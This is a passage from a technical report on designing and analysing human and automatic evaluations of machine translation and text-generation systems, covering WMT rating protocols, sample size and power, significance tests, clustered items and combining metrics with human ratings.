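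The number of outputs shown per screen changed the order of some systems. With one output, the translation system CommandA-MT led the human translation by 76.5 to 75.5. With three, the human translation led by 81.3 to 78.1. Results with two outputs resembled those with one, and results with four resembled those with three. It isn't clear which order is right. Raters who see several alternatives may recognise the strengths of a free human translation, or they may just be marking differently. Every system also scored higher with three outputs than with one, so researchers can't compare scores from a three-output study with scores from a one-output study.

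Showing outputs together could create a new bias if a good translation makes its neighbours look worse. Zouhar and colleagues tested this by comparing the scores that the same translation received next to stronger and weaker ones. A stronger neighbour lowered its score by about 0.5 points on average. With three outputs, the effect was 0.6 points when they measured the neighbours' quality by the best one and 1.4 when they used the average. A translation's position on the screen and its similarity to its neighbours made very little difference.

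If A and B always appeared together, this contrast would exaggerate the better system's lead without reversing it. It could reverse a close comparison if A usually appeared next to strong systems and B next to weak ones, so the researcher should choose at random which systems appear next to each.

The experiment is less informative about a study with only two systems. Its two-output screens paired systems at random, so two given translations of a text were usually on different screens, and it didn't test a design in which the two systems' outputs always share a screen. *Refined Assessment for Translation Evaluation* gave its in-house evaluators eight translations at once. They marked far more errors than WMT's raters, but showing eight at once is unlikely to be the reason, since the raters in the Japanese experiment marked fewer errors when they saw more translations.

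### The WMT26 human evaluation

WMT adopted contrastive ESA for its 2026 evaluation, with three outputs on each screen and the rest of the document visible. For speech, WMT26 (2026) planned to have raters judge the translations against the original video instead of a transcript. The organisers wanted to include almost every system, but collecting the same number of ratings for each would have been very expensive. They therefore planned to use dynamic sampling, which shows weaker systems less often as the evaluation goes on. Further ratings of a system that is clearly far behind add little information, while separating two close systems near the top takes many more.

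*In the Blind* (Kanojia, Lo and colleagues, 2026) counts 102,060 annotated items, 561,481 marked errors and 48 systems in the published ratings. The ratings came from 383 people, and the busiest supplied only 3.8% of the total, so no single person's taste could dominate the overall result.

Dynamic sampling makes the averages harder to interpret. A system whose first ratings are too low by chance is sampled less often afterwards, so its average has less chance to recover, whereas one whose first ratings are too high gets more ratings, which tend to correct its average. Requiring a minimum number of ratings for every system limits this problem. The systems that are still sampled often also appear alongside stronger systems later on, which could slightly lower their scores, though an effect of about a point matters only between systems with close scores.

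Systems are also rated on different items. Suppose A and B are equally good and both score 90 on easy texts and 60 on hard ones. If 70% of A's ratings are on easy texts and only 50% of B's are, A appears to lead with an average of 81 to B's 75. Kanojia and colleagues avoided this problem by comparing two systems only on the segments or documents for which both had ratings, and they treated the overall ranking as descriptive only.

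The researchers were particularly interested in one entry, a set of translations they had selected automatically from several models' outputs to serve as references. Human translations made from scratch scored 6.4 points higher than this entry when the same person rated both, and 5.3 points higher when different people did. For machine translations that people had corrected, the leads were 5.1 and 6.2 points. With different raters, the first lead was only 1.1 points smaller and the second only 1.1 points larger, which suggests that the division of work among raters did not create the gap.

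How they averaged the scores mattered more. When every segment counted equally, their entry scored 75.8 and came 13th of 44 systems. When they averaged within each document first, it scored 67.4 and came 20th, while the human-corrected translations rose from eighth to second. The main reason is that each speech document was a single segment, while a software document had up to 37. Speech, the entry's weakest domain, therefore made up 20% of its segments but 66% of its documents. The published ratings include no statement of which average the official scores use.

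Whether a difference is detectable can depend on whether segments or documents count equally. Outside speech, the human-corrected translations led Kanojia and colleagues' entry by 2.2 points when segments counted equally, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.7 to 3.7. When documents counted equally, the lead was 1.0 point and the interval included zero.

Scores from 2026 are also not comparable with those from 2025, because the two years' guidelines give the numbers different meanings. For a new task on finding error-free translations, WMT counted a segment as error-free if it scored at least 85 and had no marked errors, and warned against applying that threshold to other ratings. Only the older ESA scores were available for developing *Pterodactyl* (2026), an automatic evaluation system. The best threshold on those scores might not suit the new ones, so the system was designed to work over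 a range of thresholds.

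## Setting the sample size and testing the difference

In the constructed example, system A leads system B by 2.0 points in human ratings of 100 items and by 0.8 points on an automatic metric over 2,000 items. A different sample of items would have given somewhat different leads. Statistical methods estimate how much the leads would vary between samples, and so whether A's lead could be due to the choice of items.

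### Confidence intervals and p-values

The standard error measures how far a sample's average typically falls from the true average. For independent items, it is the standard deviation of the per-item differences divided by the square root of the number of items, which for the human ratings is 20/√100 = 2.0 points. An approximate 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors on either side of the observed lead.

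| Evidence | A's lead | Standard error | 95% interval | *p* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, 100 items | 2.0 | 2.0 | −1.9 to 5.9 | 0.32 |
| Metric, 2,000 items | 0.8 | 0.27 | 0.3 to 1.3 | 0.003 |

If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true difference. The human ratings are compatible with anything from B being almost 2 points better to A being almost 6 points better.

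The *p*-value is the probability of a lead at least this large, in either direction, if the true difference were zero. A result is conventionally called significant if *p* is below 0.05. As Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025) point out in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, this is the same as checking whether the 95% interval excludes zero. The human ratings give a *p* of 0.32, which does not mean a 32% chance that the systems are equal. With no prior reason to favour either system, the ratings imply a probability of about 84% that A is better. That may be enough for a low-stakes decision but not for a published claim.

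The metric's interval excludes zero, but it accounts only for variation from the choice of items, not for bias in the metric. If the metric overrates A by 1 point relative to B, the corrected interval runs from −0.7 to 0.3, so A's lead is no longer significant.

### Power and exaggeration

Statistical power is the probability that a study detects a difference of a given size if the difference exists. Researchers often aim for 80%. With the usual 0.05 threshold, this takes about

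n = (2.8 × standard deviation / true difference)²

independent items. If A's true lead in human ratings is 2.0 points, the study needs (2.8 × 20/2.0)² = 784 items. Halving the difference quadruples that number.

| Items rated | Smallest significant lead | Power | Average significant lead for A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3.9 | 17% | 5.0 |
| 200 | 2.8 | 29% | 3.7 |
| 400 | 2.0 | 52% | 2.8 |
| 784 | 1.4 | 80% | 2.3 |

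With 100 items, an observed lead has to be about twice the true difference to be significant. Five studies in six would miss A's advantage, and those that found it would report an average lead of 5.0 points, two and a half times the true lead. If journals and conferences mainly accept significant results, readers will mostly see exaggerated leads. A significant result can also favour the wrong system. If A's true lead were only 0.5 points, about 6% of studies with 100 items would find a significant difference, and nearly a quarter of those would favour B.

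The true lead of 2.0 is an assumption here, although it matches the observed lead. *With Little Power Comes Great Responsibility* (Card, Henderson and colleagues, 2020) advises against calculating power from a study's own result. That calculation only restates the *p*-value, since a result with a *p* of exactly 0.05 always gives about 50% power. The sample size should be large enough to detect the smallest difference that would matter to whoever uses the result.

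### What typical studies can detect

Card and colleagues examined 41 papers with human ratings from a 2019 conference, which contained 117 comparisons of a new system with the best existing one. In 69% of the comparisons, people rated 100 items or fewer, and three ratings per item was the most common choice. Card and colleagues then simulated such studies, using larger sets of ratings to estimate how much items and raters vary. With 100 items and three raters, statistical power (the chance of detecting a real difference) was below 80% unless the systems differed by about 20 points on a 100-point scale. Even with the least noisy ratings, detecting a 5-point difference took ten or more ratings for each of the 100 items.

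The same study estimates that a translation test set of 2,000 sentences gives about 75% power to detect a 1-point difference in BLEU. The estimate comes from four comparisons of English–German systems, so it may not hold for other languages or newer systems. It also covers only differences in BLEU scores, not differences in human ratings.

Small differences between summarisation systems are also hard to detect. In *Revisiting the Gold Standard* (Liu, Fabbri and colleagues, 2022), crowdworkers checked which facts from a reference summary appeared in each system's summary. Raters agreed well on this narrow question, but 50 to 100 documents still gave 80% power only when the systems' ROUGE-1 recall differed by more than 5 points. For differences of 1 or 2 points, power was about 20% with 100 documents and 50% with 500.

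If every pair in that last group had the same true difference, five times as many documents should have raised power from 20% to about 70%. The slower rise suggests that some pairs with a ROUGE gap of 1 or 2 points hardly differed in the human scores. Liu and colleagues describe the ROUGE gap as only a proxy for the true difference.

*Preferences of a Voice-First Nation* (Anand, Sankar and colleagues, 2026) measured how quickly a ranking settles. More than 1,900 people made over 120,000 comparisons between seven systems that read text aloud in Indian languages. To get a ranking that had a correlation of at least 0.95 with the final one, the researchers needed about 100 raters for seven systems but about 200 for five. With 200 raters, they needed about 1,000 sentences to rank five or seven systems and about 500 to rank three.

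Five systems need more raters than seven because the target is stricter for a short list. Swapping two neighbours lowers the rank correlation to 0.96 in a list of seven and to 0.90 in a list of five. A ranking of seven can therefore meet the target with its top two systems in the wrong order. Rating speech is a different task from rating text, so these rater numbers are no guide to how many people should rate translations or summaries.

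### Ratings on a scale with few steps

Ratings from 1 to 6 are ordinal, meaning they have an order but not necessarily equal steps. Averaging such ratings can misrepresent what raters prefer and waste information.

An ordinal model instead assumes that each rater has a continuous impression of quality, which becomes a higher rating each time it passes a threshold. In a common version, the probability of rating *i* is

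P(rating = i) = Φ(τᵢ − q) − Φ(τᵢ₋₁ − q)

where *q* is the system's quality, the τ values are the thresholds, and Φ(x) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Suppose a scale has four ratings and thresholds at −1, 0 and 1. A system with *q* = 0 gets the four ratings in 16%, 34%, 34% and 16% of cases, from lowest to highest. With *q* = 0.5, the shares are 7%, 24%, 38% and 31%. A program estimates the thresholds and the difference in *q* together.

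Howcroft and Rieser (2021), in *What happens if you treat ordinal ratings as interval data?*, simulated rating studies based on several existing datasets and analysed each study with two models, one treating the ratings as ordinal and the other as interval data. The ordinal model detected real differences more often in every setting. With 50 items it had about as much power as the interval model had with 100, and its advantage was greatest when ratings were noisy and differences were small.

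The saving may be smaller in practice. Howcroft and Rieser generated their ratings from an ordinal model, which favours the ordinal analysis, and ran only 100 simulated studies per setting, so each estimate of power could be off by up to 10 percentage points. Most of their data also came from 6-point scales, and a 0–100 scale loses less information because its steps are much finer. But an ordinal analysis needs no extra ratings, and it is the better default for short scales.

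### Two tests for paired scores

Both systems should produce outputs for the same items, so that an easy text raises both scores and its effect mostly cancels out of the difference. Two methods of testing the difference then work for almost any score, including BLEU, which has no simple formula for its standard error.

**Paired bootstrap**

1. From a test set of *n* items, draw *n* at random, putting each one back before drawing the next. Some items will occur several times and others not at all.
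2. Score both systems on the drawn items and record A's lead.
3. Repeat this at least 1,000 times.
4. Sort the recorded leads and discard the lowest 2.5% and the highest 2.5%. The remaining range is a 95% confidence interval.

**Paired permutation test**

This is the test behind soft pairwise accuracy, here counting leads in either direction.

1. Swap the two systems' outputs on a random half or so of the items, by tossing a coin for each, and recalculate the size of the lead.
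2. Do this *R* times, and let *c* be the number of rounds in which the lead is at least as large as the real one.
3. Calculate *p* = (c + 1)/(R + 1).

If the systems were equally good, swapping their outputs would make no systematic difference, so the permutation test shows how large a lead chance alone can produce. The first example in this report had three items, with differences of +5, −3 and +10. There are only eight ways to swap the outputs, so a program can try them all. Four of them give an average lead of at least 4 points for either system, so *p* is 0.5. With three items, *p* can never be below 0.25, however large the differences, and at least six items are needed for *p* to reach 0.05.

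The permutation test suits a decision about whether there is a difference. The bootstrap also shows how large the difference could be, but it works only if the test set resembles the texts it represents, which is doubtful when the set is small. For BLEU, either method must recalculate the pooled score after each shuffle or resample. For average ratings on several hundred items, the simple formula with 1.96 standard errors gives almost the same answer as both.

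*Statistical Significance Tests for Machine Translation Evaluation* (Koehn, 2004) introduced the paired bootstrap to translation and tested it on two systems whose BLEU scores differed by 2.0 points on a set of 30,000 sentences. Koehn divided the set into 100 test sets of 300 sentences. The better system was significantly ahead in 65 of them, so the measured power was 65%. Koehn called a system better if it led in 95% of the resamples. A researcher who would accept a win by either system would need a threshold of 97.5% to keep the total error rate at 5%.

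Experts have disagreed about whether the bootstrap finds significance too easily. Riezler and Maxwell (2005), in *On Some Pitfalls in Automatic Evaluation and Significance Testing for MT*, compared one translation system with five variants designed to be essentially equal to it. The bootstrap gave *p*-values from 0.013 to 0.039, and the permutation test gave values from 0.025 to 0.079. They concluded that the permutation test is safer. However, the permutation test also gave values of 0.05 or lower for four of the five variants, so these may not have been quite equal to the original system. All five comparisons also share that one system. *Statistical significance testing* (2020), a guide for translation researchers, cites later work in which the two methods seemed to lead to the same conclusions. SacreBLEU has offered both tests since version 2.0.

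### Items from the same source

These calculations treat the items as independent, but sentences from one document share a topic and a style, so a system that handles one badly will often handle the next badly too. In Koehn's data, one system's BLEU score ranged from 21 to 37 over blocks of 300 consecutive sentences, but only from 27 to 31 when he drew each set of 300 from across the collection.

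The design effect is the factor by which such dependence multiplies the variance of an average:

design effect = 1 + (m − 1)ρ

Here *m* is the number of items from each source, and ρ is the correlation between items from the same source. In a comparison of two systems, ρ should describe the per-item differences, not the raw scores, because a hard document that lowers both scores equally doesn't change the difference between them. If the 100 rated items in the example came from 10 documents and ρ were 0.1, the design effect would be 1.9. The standard error would rise from 2.0 to 2.8 points, as if people had rated only 53 independent items.

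Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured this effect in tests of language models. One test consists of school mathematics problems, many of them variants of the same template. With 100 problems from 100 templates, a small model's score had a standard deviation of 2.7 percentage points over repeated draws. With ten variants of each of ten templates, it was 9.2 points. Intervals that treated the problems as independent contained the true score only 51% of the time. Variants of a template are much more alike than paragraphs of an article, so the effect will be smaller in most text-generation studies.

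The usual remedy is to draw whole documents in the bootstrap, or swap them in the permutation test, but this needs a reasonable number of documents. In Qiu's study, drawing whole templates raised coverage only to 85% with ten templates. In a programming test, coverage with the same approach was 53% when all the tasks came from two sources, and 0% when they came from one, because there was nothing to resample. WMT25's English literary segments have the same problem. They all come from a single story, so no calculation on them can show how a system would do on other stories.

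Results from earlier systems can help plan a test. For the programming test, Qiu used ten earlier systems to predict how much the spread of a typical new system's score would increase if the tasks were concentrated in fewer sources. The prediction was within 3% when the tasks came from at least two sources.

### Several ratings of one item, or from one person

Ratings of the same item are not independent, so rating 100 items three times each gives a less precise average than rating 300 items once each. Suppose that 100 of the example's variance of 400 comes from real differences between items and 300 from noise in the ratings. Rating 100 items three times each gives a standard error of √(100/100 + 300/300) = 1.4 points, while rating 300 items once each gives √(400/300), or about 1.2. A researcher who entered all 300 ratings of the 100 items into the simple formula would report 1.2 instead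 of 1.4.

Raters also differ in which system they prefer, and adding items does not remove this error. Suppose individual raters' true preferences for A over B have a standard deviation of 3 points. With three raters, this alone adds a standard error of 3/√3 ≈ 1.7 points. A study of 784 items would then have less than 20% power to detect a 2-point lead, instead of 80%. With 30 raters, it would have about 60%. Having few raters matters less if the claim concerns only those people, such as a company's own editors.

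A mixed-effects model handles both kinds of repetition. In the notation of a common statistics package, Howcroft and Rieser write it as

rating ~ system + (system | participant) + (system | item)

The first term is the difference between the systems. The second allows each rater to be strict or lenient and to favour one system, and the third does the same for items. The standard error of the difference then depends on the number of raters and items as well as the number of ratings. However, three raters provide very little information about how much raters vary.

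### Small test sets

With few items, even a correct formula for independent data can give confidence intervals that are too narrow. Bowyer and colleagues simulated tests with right-or-wrong answers and found that, with 100 items, nominal 95% intervals from the usual formula contained the true accuracy 92.5% of the time, and less often with fewer items. The bootstrap did no better, and comparisons of two systems on the same items had similar problems.

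If a system answers all 20 questions correctly, the usual formula gives an interval from 100% to 100%. The bootstrap gives the same result because every bootstrap sample contains only correct answers. The Wilson interval, an alternative formula for proportions, gives a far more sensible range of 84% to 100%. A Bayesian calculation that starts by treating every accuracy as equally likely gives almost the same range. Bowyer and colleagues recommend either method for a single system, and a Bayesian method for comparing two systems.

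Their simulations included many systems with accuracies near 0% or 100%, where the usual formula is least reliable. The formula generally works better for average differences between 0–100 ratings, unless a few disastrous outputs dominate the result. Evaluations that count rare events, such as dangerous errors in medical summaries, also produce rates near 0%, so the formula can be unreliable even with several hundred items.

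### Many comparisons

If two systems are equally good, a test at the 0.05 level will still find a significant difference 5% of the time. A researcher who tests five unrelated criteria has a 23% chance of at least one false finding. For *k* independent tests at level *p*, the chance is

1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

Riezler and Maxwell give the example of 15 systems, which form 105 pairs. If all the systems are equal, the formula gives a 99.5% chance of at least one false difference. The true chance is somewhat lower because each system appears in 14 pairs, so the tests are not independent.

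The Bonferroni correction divides the significance threshold by the number of tests, *k*, so with 105 pairs the threshold falls from 0.05 to about 0.0005. This would raise the number of items in the example from 784 to almost 1,900. The Holm method is never less powerful than Bonferroni. It compares the smallest *p*-value with 0.05/*k*, the next with 0.05/(*k* − 1) and so on, and stops at the first *p*-value above its threshold. If a study has one main comparison chosen in advance, that comparison needs no correction.

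Corrections for multiple tests used to be rare. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Testing Statistical Significance in Natural Language Processing* (Dror, Baumer and colleagues, 2018) surveyed 180 experimental papers from a 2017 conference and found that 63 reported a significance test. Of 110 papers that used several datasets, three corrected for the number of tests.

Repeatedly testing the results while ratings come in also raises the chance of a false finding. A researcher who tests after each fifth of the data and stops at the first significant result has about a 14% chance of a false finding, rather than 5%.

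### Ranking clusters

Organisers of large evaluations often group systems into clusters that share a rank when the data do not show which is better. In the speech study, Eleven Labs v3 and Sonic 3 share second place, with scores of 1,056 and 1,051. Anand and colleagues ranked one system above another only if its whole 95% interval lay above the other's.

This rule is stricter than a test of the difference, because two systems with overlapping intervals can still differ significantly. The two intervals extend about 2 and 3 points on either side of the scores, so the standard error of the difference is roughly 2 points. A gap of more than 5 points would probably be significant in a direct test, at least before correcting for the 21 pairs.

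Clusters can also hide significant differences between the systems in them. Suppose A, B and C score 80, 77 and 74, and a difference must be at least 4 points to be significant. A is significantly better than C, but B isn't significantly different from either. Putting all three in one cluster hides A's lead over C, while splitting them would separate B from A or C without evidence. Giving each system a range of ranks avoids both problems. A system's best possible rank is one more than the number of systems significantly better than it, and its worst is the total number of systems minus the number significantly worse than it. A then has ranks 1–2, B 1–3 and C 2–3.

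At WMT25, Kocmi and colleagues found the human translation in the winning cluster for only 6 of 15 language pairs. Being in that cluster doesn't prove that a system is as good as the best one, because a study with fewer ratings would have more systems in its winning cluster.

### Showing that two systems are about equal

"No significant difference" can mean that two systems are nearly equal or that the study was too small to detect a difference. The 2018 claim of human parity in translation rested on such a result. To show that two systems are nearly equal, a researcher has to choose a margin, the largest difference that would not matter, and show that the true difference lies within it.

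Suppose the buyer in the example would ignore a difference of less than 3 points. An equivalence test consists of two one-sided tests, each at the 0.05 level:

(lead + margin) / standard error > 1.645

(margin − lead) / standard error > 1.645

The first test can rule out a B lead of 3 points or more, and the second can rule out an A lead of that size. With 100 items, the values are (2 + 3)/2 = 2.5 and (3 − 2)/2 = 0.5. The ratings therefore rule out a large lead for B but not for A, so they don't show that the systems are equivalent. Both tests pass exactly when the 90% confidence interval lies entirely within the margin.

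| Study | A's lead | 90% interval | Significant difference? | Equivalent within 3 points? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 items | 2.0 | −1.3 to 5.3 | No | Not shown |
| 784 items | 0.4 | −0.8 to 1.6 | No | Yes |
| 784 items | 1.6 | 0.4 to 2.8 | Yes | Yes |
| 784 items | 4.0 | 2.8 to 5.2 | Yes | Not shown |

In the third row, A is better, but by too little to matter to the buyer. The margin has to be based on how the system will be used and set before anyone sees the ratings, because almost any result will pass if the margin is wide enough. If the systems are truly equal, a test with a 3-point margin needs about 380 independent items to reach 80% power.

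### A planning procedure

1. **Choose the smallest difference that matters.** The buyer's 3 points would do. A lead from a small pilot study is a poor choice because it may be far from the truth.
2. **Estimate the variation.** A pilot or an earlier study gives the standard deviation of the per-item differences. With 30 pilot items and an estimate of 20 points, the true value could plausibly be as high as 27, which would require 80% more items, so it is wise to plan for a value above the estimate.
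3. **Calculate a first sample size.** With a standard deviation of 20 and a difference of 3 points, 80% power takes (2.8 × 20/3)² or about 350 independent items.
4. **Allow for documents.** With five items per document and ρ = 0.1, the design effect is 1.4, and the study needs about 490 items from 98 documents.
5. **Allow for raters.** The standard error can be at most 3/2.8 = 1.07 points, which is a variance of 1.15. If raters' preferences between the systems have a standard deviation of 3 points, 20 raters use up 9/20 = 0.45 of this. The items may contribute the remaining 0.70, which takes about 800 items. With 40 raters, about 600 would do. With three raters, the raters' share alone is 3.0, so no number of items is enough.
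6. **Simulate anything more complicated.** Card and colleagues recommend writing a program that generates artificial ratings with the assumed difference and variation, then runs the planned test on them. After a thousand or more rounds, the share with a significant result in the right direction is the power. This works for ordinal ratings, unequal workloads and metrics such as BLEU.
7. **Compare the cost with the budget.** If the study is too expensive, clearer instructions may reduce the noise in the ratings, and combining them with automatic scores may reduce the number needed. Otherwise the researcher can aim to detect only a larger difference, or not run the study.
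8. **Write down the plan before collecting ratings.** It should name the main comparison, the test, any correction for further comparisons, the margin for equivalence and the number of items at which rating stops.

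## Combining human ratings with automatic scores

In WMT's 2020 evaluation, human raters and most metrics disagreed about which of two translation systems was better. When people rated the systems again, the new ratings agreed with the metrics. Wei and Jia use this case to show that noise alone can make a human study rank systems in the wrong order. Metrics suffer mainly from bias rather than noise, so combining human ratings with metric scores can give a better estimate than human ratings alone.

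### When a metric beats a small human study

Suppose system A's true lead over system B is 1 point, and a human study estimates it with a standard error of 2 points. The study will put B ahead about 31% of the time. An automatic metric that understates A's lead by half a point, with a standard error of 0.27, will put B ahead only about 3% of the time. But if the metric understated the lead by 1.5 points, it would put B ahead about 97% of the time, and its scores would vary no more than before.

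To find out how often metrics do better than people, researchers need to know which system is really better, and they have only noisy human ratings to tell them. Wei and Jia correct for this by splitting the rate at which a metric and a human study disagree about a pair of systems:

disagreement = c₀ × noise + bias + c₁ × variance

- Noise is the probability that the human study gets the order wrong.
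- Bias is 0 if the metric would give the right order on an unlimited test set, and 1 if it would give the wrong one.
- Variance is the probability that the metric's order on a real test set differs from its order on an unlimited one.
- c₀ is twice the probability that the metric is right, minus 1.
- c₁ is 1 if the bias is 0, and −1 if the bias is 1.

For the earlier example of a metric that is right on 95% of pairs and a human study that is right on 90%, this gives 0.9 × 0.10 + 0 + 0.05 = 0.14.

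Wei and Jia estimated these terms by redrawing the ratings and test items 10,000 times. On 1,324 pairs of translation systems, a metric that always gave the true order would still have disagreed with the human ratings on about 5% of pairs. BERTScore disagreed on 10.2%, made up of 8.6 points of bias, 1.3 of variance and 0.3 of noise. Noise adds little because the pairs that people find hard to order are mostly ones on which the metric is also close to guessing. On those pairs, a wrong human label makes an incorrect metric look right about as often as it makes a correct one look wrong.

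The correction can't detect when the original raters happened to put a close pair in the wrong order, because redrawing the ratings treats the order in the full data as the true one.

With the noise removed, Wei and Jia could compare metrics with human studies of different sizes. A human study needs 600 judgements per system to match BERTScore, or 300 if the raters are hypothetical "perfect annotators", who always give an output its average human score. Because scores vary between items, Wei and Jia calculate that even perfect annotators would need at least 10,000 judgements to detect a 1-point difference. Metrics therefore also have an advantage when two systems are close. The human study is then little better than chance, so a metric only has to be right clearly more than half the time to beat it.

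That advantage is an average over many pairs of systems. For a given pair, the smaller the true difference, the more easily a metric's bias can reverse it. The finding also doesn't extend to summarisation, where no metric came close to expert raters, no matter how few judgements the experts gave.

### Correcting the human estimate

A researcher with both kinds of evidence doesn't have to choose between them. Gao, Sicilia and Shi (2026), in *Which Metrics Save the Most Human Annotation?*, describe prediction-powered evaluation, which uses a metric to remove some of the noise from a human estimate. People rate both systems' outputs for a random sample of L items, and the metric scores those outputs as well as the outputs for U further items. The estimated lead is

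lead = d̄ + λ(f̄ᵤ − f̄ₗ)

where d̄ is A's average lead in the human ratings, f̄ₗ is its average lead on the metric for the same rated items, f̄ᵤ is its average lead on the metric for the unrated items, and λ is a weight.

The term in brackets shows whether the rated sample happened to favour one of the systems. If the metric puts A further ahead on the rated items than on the others, the rated items probably favoured A, so the formula lowers A's estimated lead.

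The metric's bias cancels because it affects both averages. If the metric overrates A by 1 point on every item, f̄ᵤ and f̄ₗ both rise by 1 and their difference stays the same. The bias can also vary from item to item. Because the rated items are a random sample, the two averages have the same expected value, so the correction is zero on average whatever the metric measures.

The weight decides how much the correction helps. Let σ_d and σ_f be the standard deviations of the human and metric differences, and *r* the correlation between them. The variance of the estimate is

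[σ_d² − 2λrσ_dσ_f + λ²σ_f²(1 + L/U)] / L

This is lowest when

λ = rσ_d / [σ_f(1 + L/U)]

and the variance is then

(σ_d²/L) × [1 − r²U/(L + U)]

The first factor is the variance of the human ratings alone, and the second is never above 1. With the best weight, adding a metric therefore can't make the estimate less precise, and a metric uncorrelated with the human ratings gets a weight of zero. A fixed weight of 1 can make it less precise. In the running example, it would raise the standard error from 2.0 to 2.1 if the correlation were only 0.2. The best weight also converts between scales, so the metric can run from 0 to 1 while people rate from 0 to 100.

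### The running example again

People rated 100 of the 2,000 items, and A led by 2.0 points in their ratings, with a standard deviation of 20. On the metric, A led by 0.8 points across all 2,000 items, with a standard deviation of 12. Suppose the correlation between the human and metric differences is 0.5, and A's lead on the metric was 1.8 points on the rated items and 0.75 on the other 1,900.

The best weight is 0.5 × 20 / [12 × (1 + 100/1,900)] = 0.79. The estimated lead is 2.0 + 0.79 × (0.75 − 1.8), or about 1.2 points. The standard error is

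√[4 × (1 − 0.25 × 0.95)] ≈ 1.75

instead of 2.0, and the 95% interval runs from B ahead by 2.3 to A ahead by 4.6. The comparison is still undecided. The 1,900 extra items have narrowed the interval by about an eighth.

A study that uses only human ratings needs 784 rated items for 80% power to detect a 2-point lead. Adding automatic scores that have a correlation of 0.5 with the ratings lowers that number by a quarter, to about 590, if the pool of scored items is unlimited. If the pool contains only 2,000 items, the study needs about 650 rated items, because each item that people rate leaves one fewer with only an automatic score.

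### What the metrics saved on WMT data

When there are many more unrated than rated items, the share of ratings saved is *r*². Gao and colleagues average this share over all pairs of systems to get a metric's saving ratio. A ratio of 0.4 means a study needs about 40% fewer rated items for the same precision.

Prediction-powered intervals were tested on six sets of WMT data in which people had rated every item. Each of 1,000 rounds drew 20 to 200 items with their human ratings and hid the ratings of 800 others. The intervals were then compared with the difference between the systems' human ratings over the full set. Intervals based only on GEMBA, a judge model, were very narrow but contained this difference only about 30% of the time. Prediction-powered intervals with the same judge contained it close to 95% of the time and were narrower than intervals from the human ratings alone.

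But the savings were modest. This table gives the best saving ratio and BLEU's ratio in each set. It also shows how much the variance rises on average in an unpaired design, where each system produces outputs for different items.

| WMT data | Best metric | Its saving | BLEU's saving | Extra variance if unpaired, ratings only | Extra variance if unpaired, ratings and metric |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
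| English–German, 2022 | MetricX | 15.5% | 1.3% | 128% | 111% |
| English–Russian, 2022 | MetricX | 13.5% | 1.4% | 181% | 167% |
| Chinese–English, 2022 | COMET | 9.3% | 0.5% | 128% | 102% |
| English–Chinese, 2023 | CometKiwi | 18.6% | 0.3% | 16% | 11% |
| Japanese–English, 2023 | CometKiwi XXL | 10.1% | 1.6% | 18% | 12% |
| Czech–Ukrainian, 2024 | MetricX | 12.4% | 4.3% | 56% | 33% |

The correlation of 0.5 in the running example, which saves 25%, is therefore optimistic. With the savings in the table, the best metric would cut the 784 items to between 640 and 710, and BLEU would hardly change the number.

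Rating both systems on the same items (pairing) often matters more than the metric. In the English–German data, rating the two systems on different items would take more than twice as many ratings for the same precision, while the best metric reduces the number of ratings needed by less than a sixth. Pairing helped much less in 2023. Raters that year gave overall scores instead of marking errors, so more of the variation may have been rater noise, which pairing doesn't remove.

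Pairing also reduces the benefit of using the metric. Human and metric scores correlate partly because both are lower on hard texts, and subtracting one system's score from the other's removes much of this shared effect. In the Czech–Ukrainian data, the average correlation was 0.43 for single outputs but 0.25 for differences between two systems. Even so, the paired design had the lower variance in at least 92% of cases in every set.

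A metric that ranks systems well may not save the most human ratings. In the Czech–Ukrainian data, MetricX came first of 25 metrics on the saving ratio but eleventh on soft pairwise accuracy. Bias towards one system makes a metric less accurate at ranking, but it doesn't reduce the saving, because the metric only has to track how the difference between the systems varies from item to item. Even a metric that tends to prefer the worse output would help, because its weight would be negative.

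Current judge models may save more than these metrics from 2024 and earlier. At WMT26, the leading judge's score differences correlated at 0.736 with the human ones, which would suggest a saving of 54%. That is probably too high, because this correlation seems to pool all pairs of systems, so the judge's ability to tell good systems from bad ones raises it. In the 2023 English–Chinese data, CometKiwi's pooled correlation was 0.60, which would suggest a saving of 36%, about twice its actual saving. A researcher can use a pilot study to estimate the correlation for the two systems being compared, but the estimate will be rough if the study has few items.

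### Small samples of ratings

The variance formula assumes that the researcher knows the correlation and both standard deviations. In practice, the researcher has to estimate them from the same few ratings, which can make the result look too certain. In simulations by Gao and colleagues with 20 rated items and two equal systems, the usual test based on the standard error found a false difference in 7–12% of cases instead of the intended 5%. With human ratings alone, the rate was at most 6%.

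A permutation test kept the rate at about 5%. It works like the paired test described earlier, but it swaps an item's human and metric scores between the two systems together and recalculates the weight in every round. Before the first round, it subtracts the metric's average difference from the metric's difference on each item so that the metric's bias doesn't distort the test.

The test assumes that the differences between the two systems' human ratings and metric scores are spread symmetrically around their averages. This assumption may fail if one system occasionally produces a very bad output and the other never does.

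### What the method can't fix

The bias cancels only if the rated items are a random sample. In the earlier case, 80% of a company's texts are easy and A leads on them by 1 point, while B leads by 3 on the hard ones, so A's true lead is 0.2 points. If people rate 100 hard texts, the human estimate puts B ahead by 3. A metric that measured both gaps correctly would put B ahead by 3 on the rated items and A ahead by about 0.4 on the rest. With a weight of 0.5, the combined estimate still puts B ahead by 1.3. A researcher who wants extra ratings of hard texts can apply the method to the easy and hard texts separately and then weight the two groups as before.

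This rules out some otherwise sensible ways of choosing items. In *Metric Match*, Unell, Boneh and colleagues (2026) choose which items people rate in order to estimate how well a judge model agrees with human raters. Their program draws 20 random samples and keeps the one on which the judge's agreement with other models is closest to its agreement with them over all the items. This required 32.5% fewer human ratings than ordinary random sampling. Unell and colleagues accept some bias to reduce the overall error, which may be reasonable for deciding whether a judge is good enough to use. But their method estimates the judge's reliability, not the difference between two systems, and a sample chosen this way no longer guarantees that the metric's bias cancels.

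Extra metric scores also don't make up for having few raters. Suppose, as before, that raters' preferences between the systems have a standard deviation of 3 points. With three raters, the standard error in the running example is 2.65 points without the metric and 2.46 with it, so the metric reduces it by 7% instead of 13%. Gao and colleagues don't model disagreement between raters, so a researcher with a small panel has to add this source of error separately.

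Any fault in the raters or the criterion also affects the result. The method estimates the ratings these raters would give if they rated every item, and more metric data cannot show whether they noticed the errors that matter or answered the right question.

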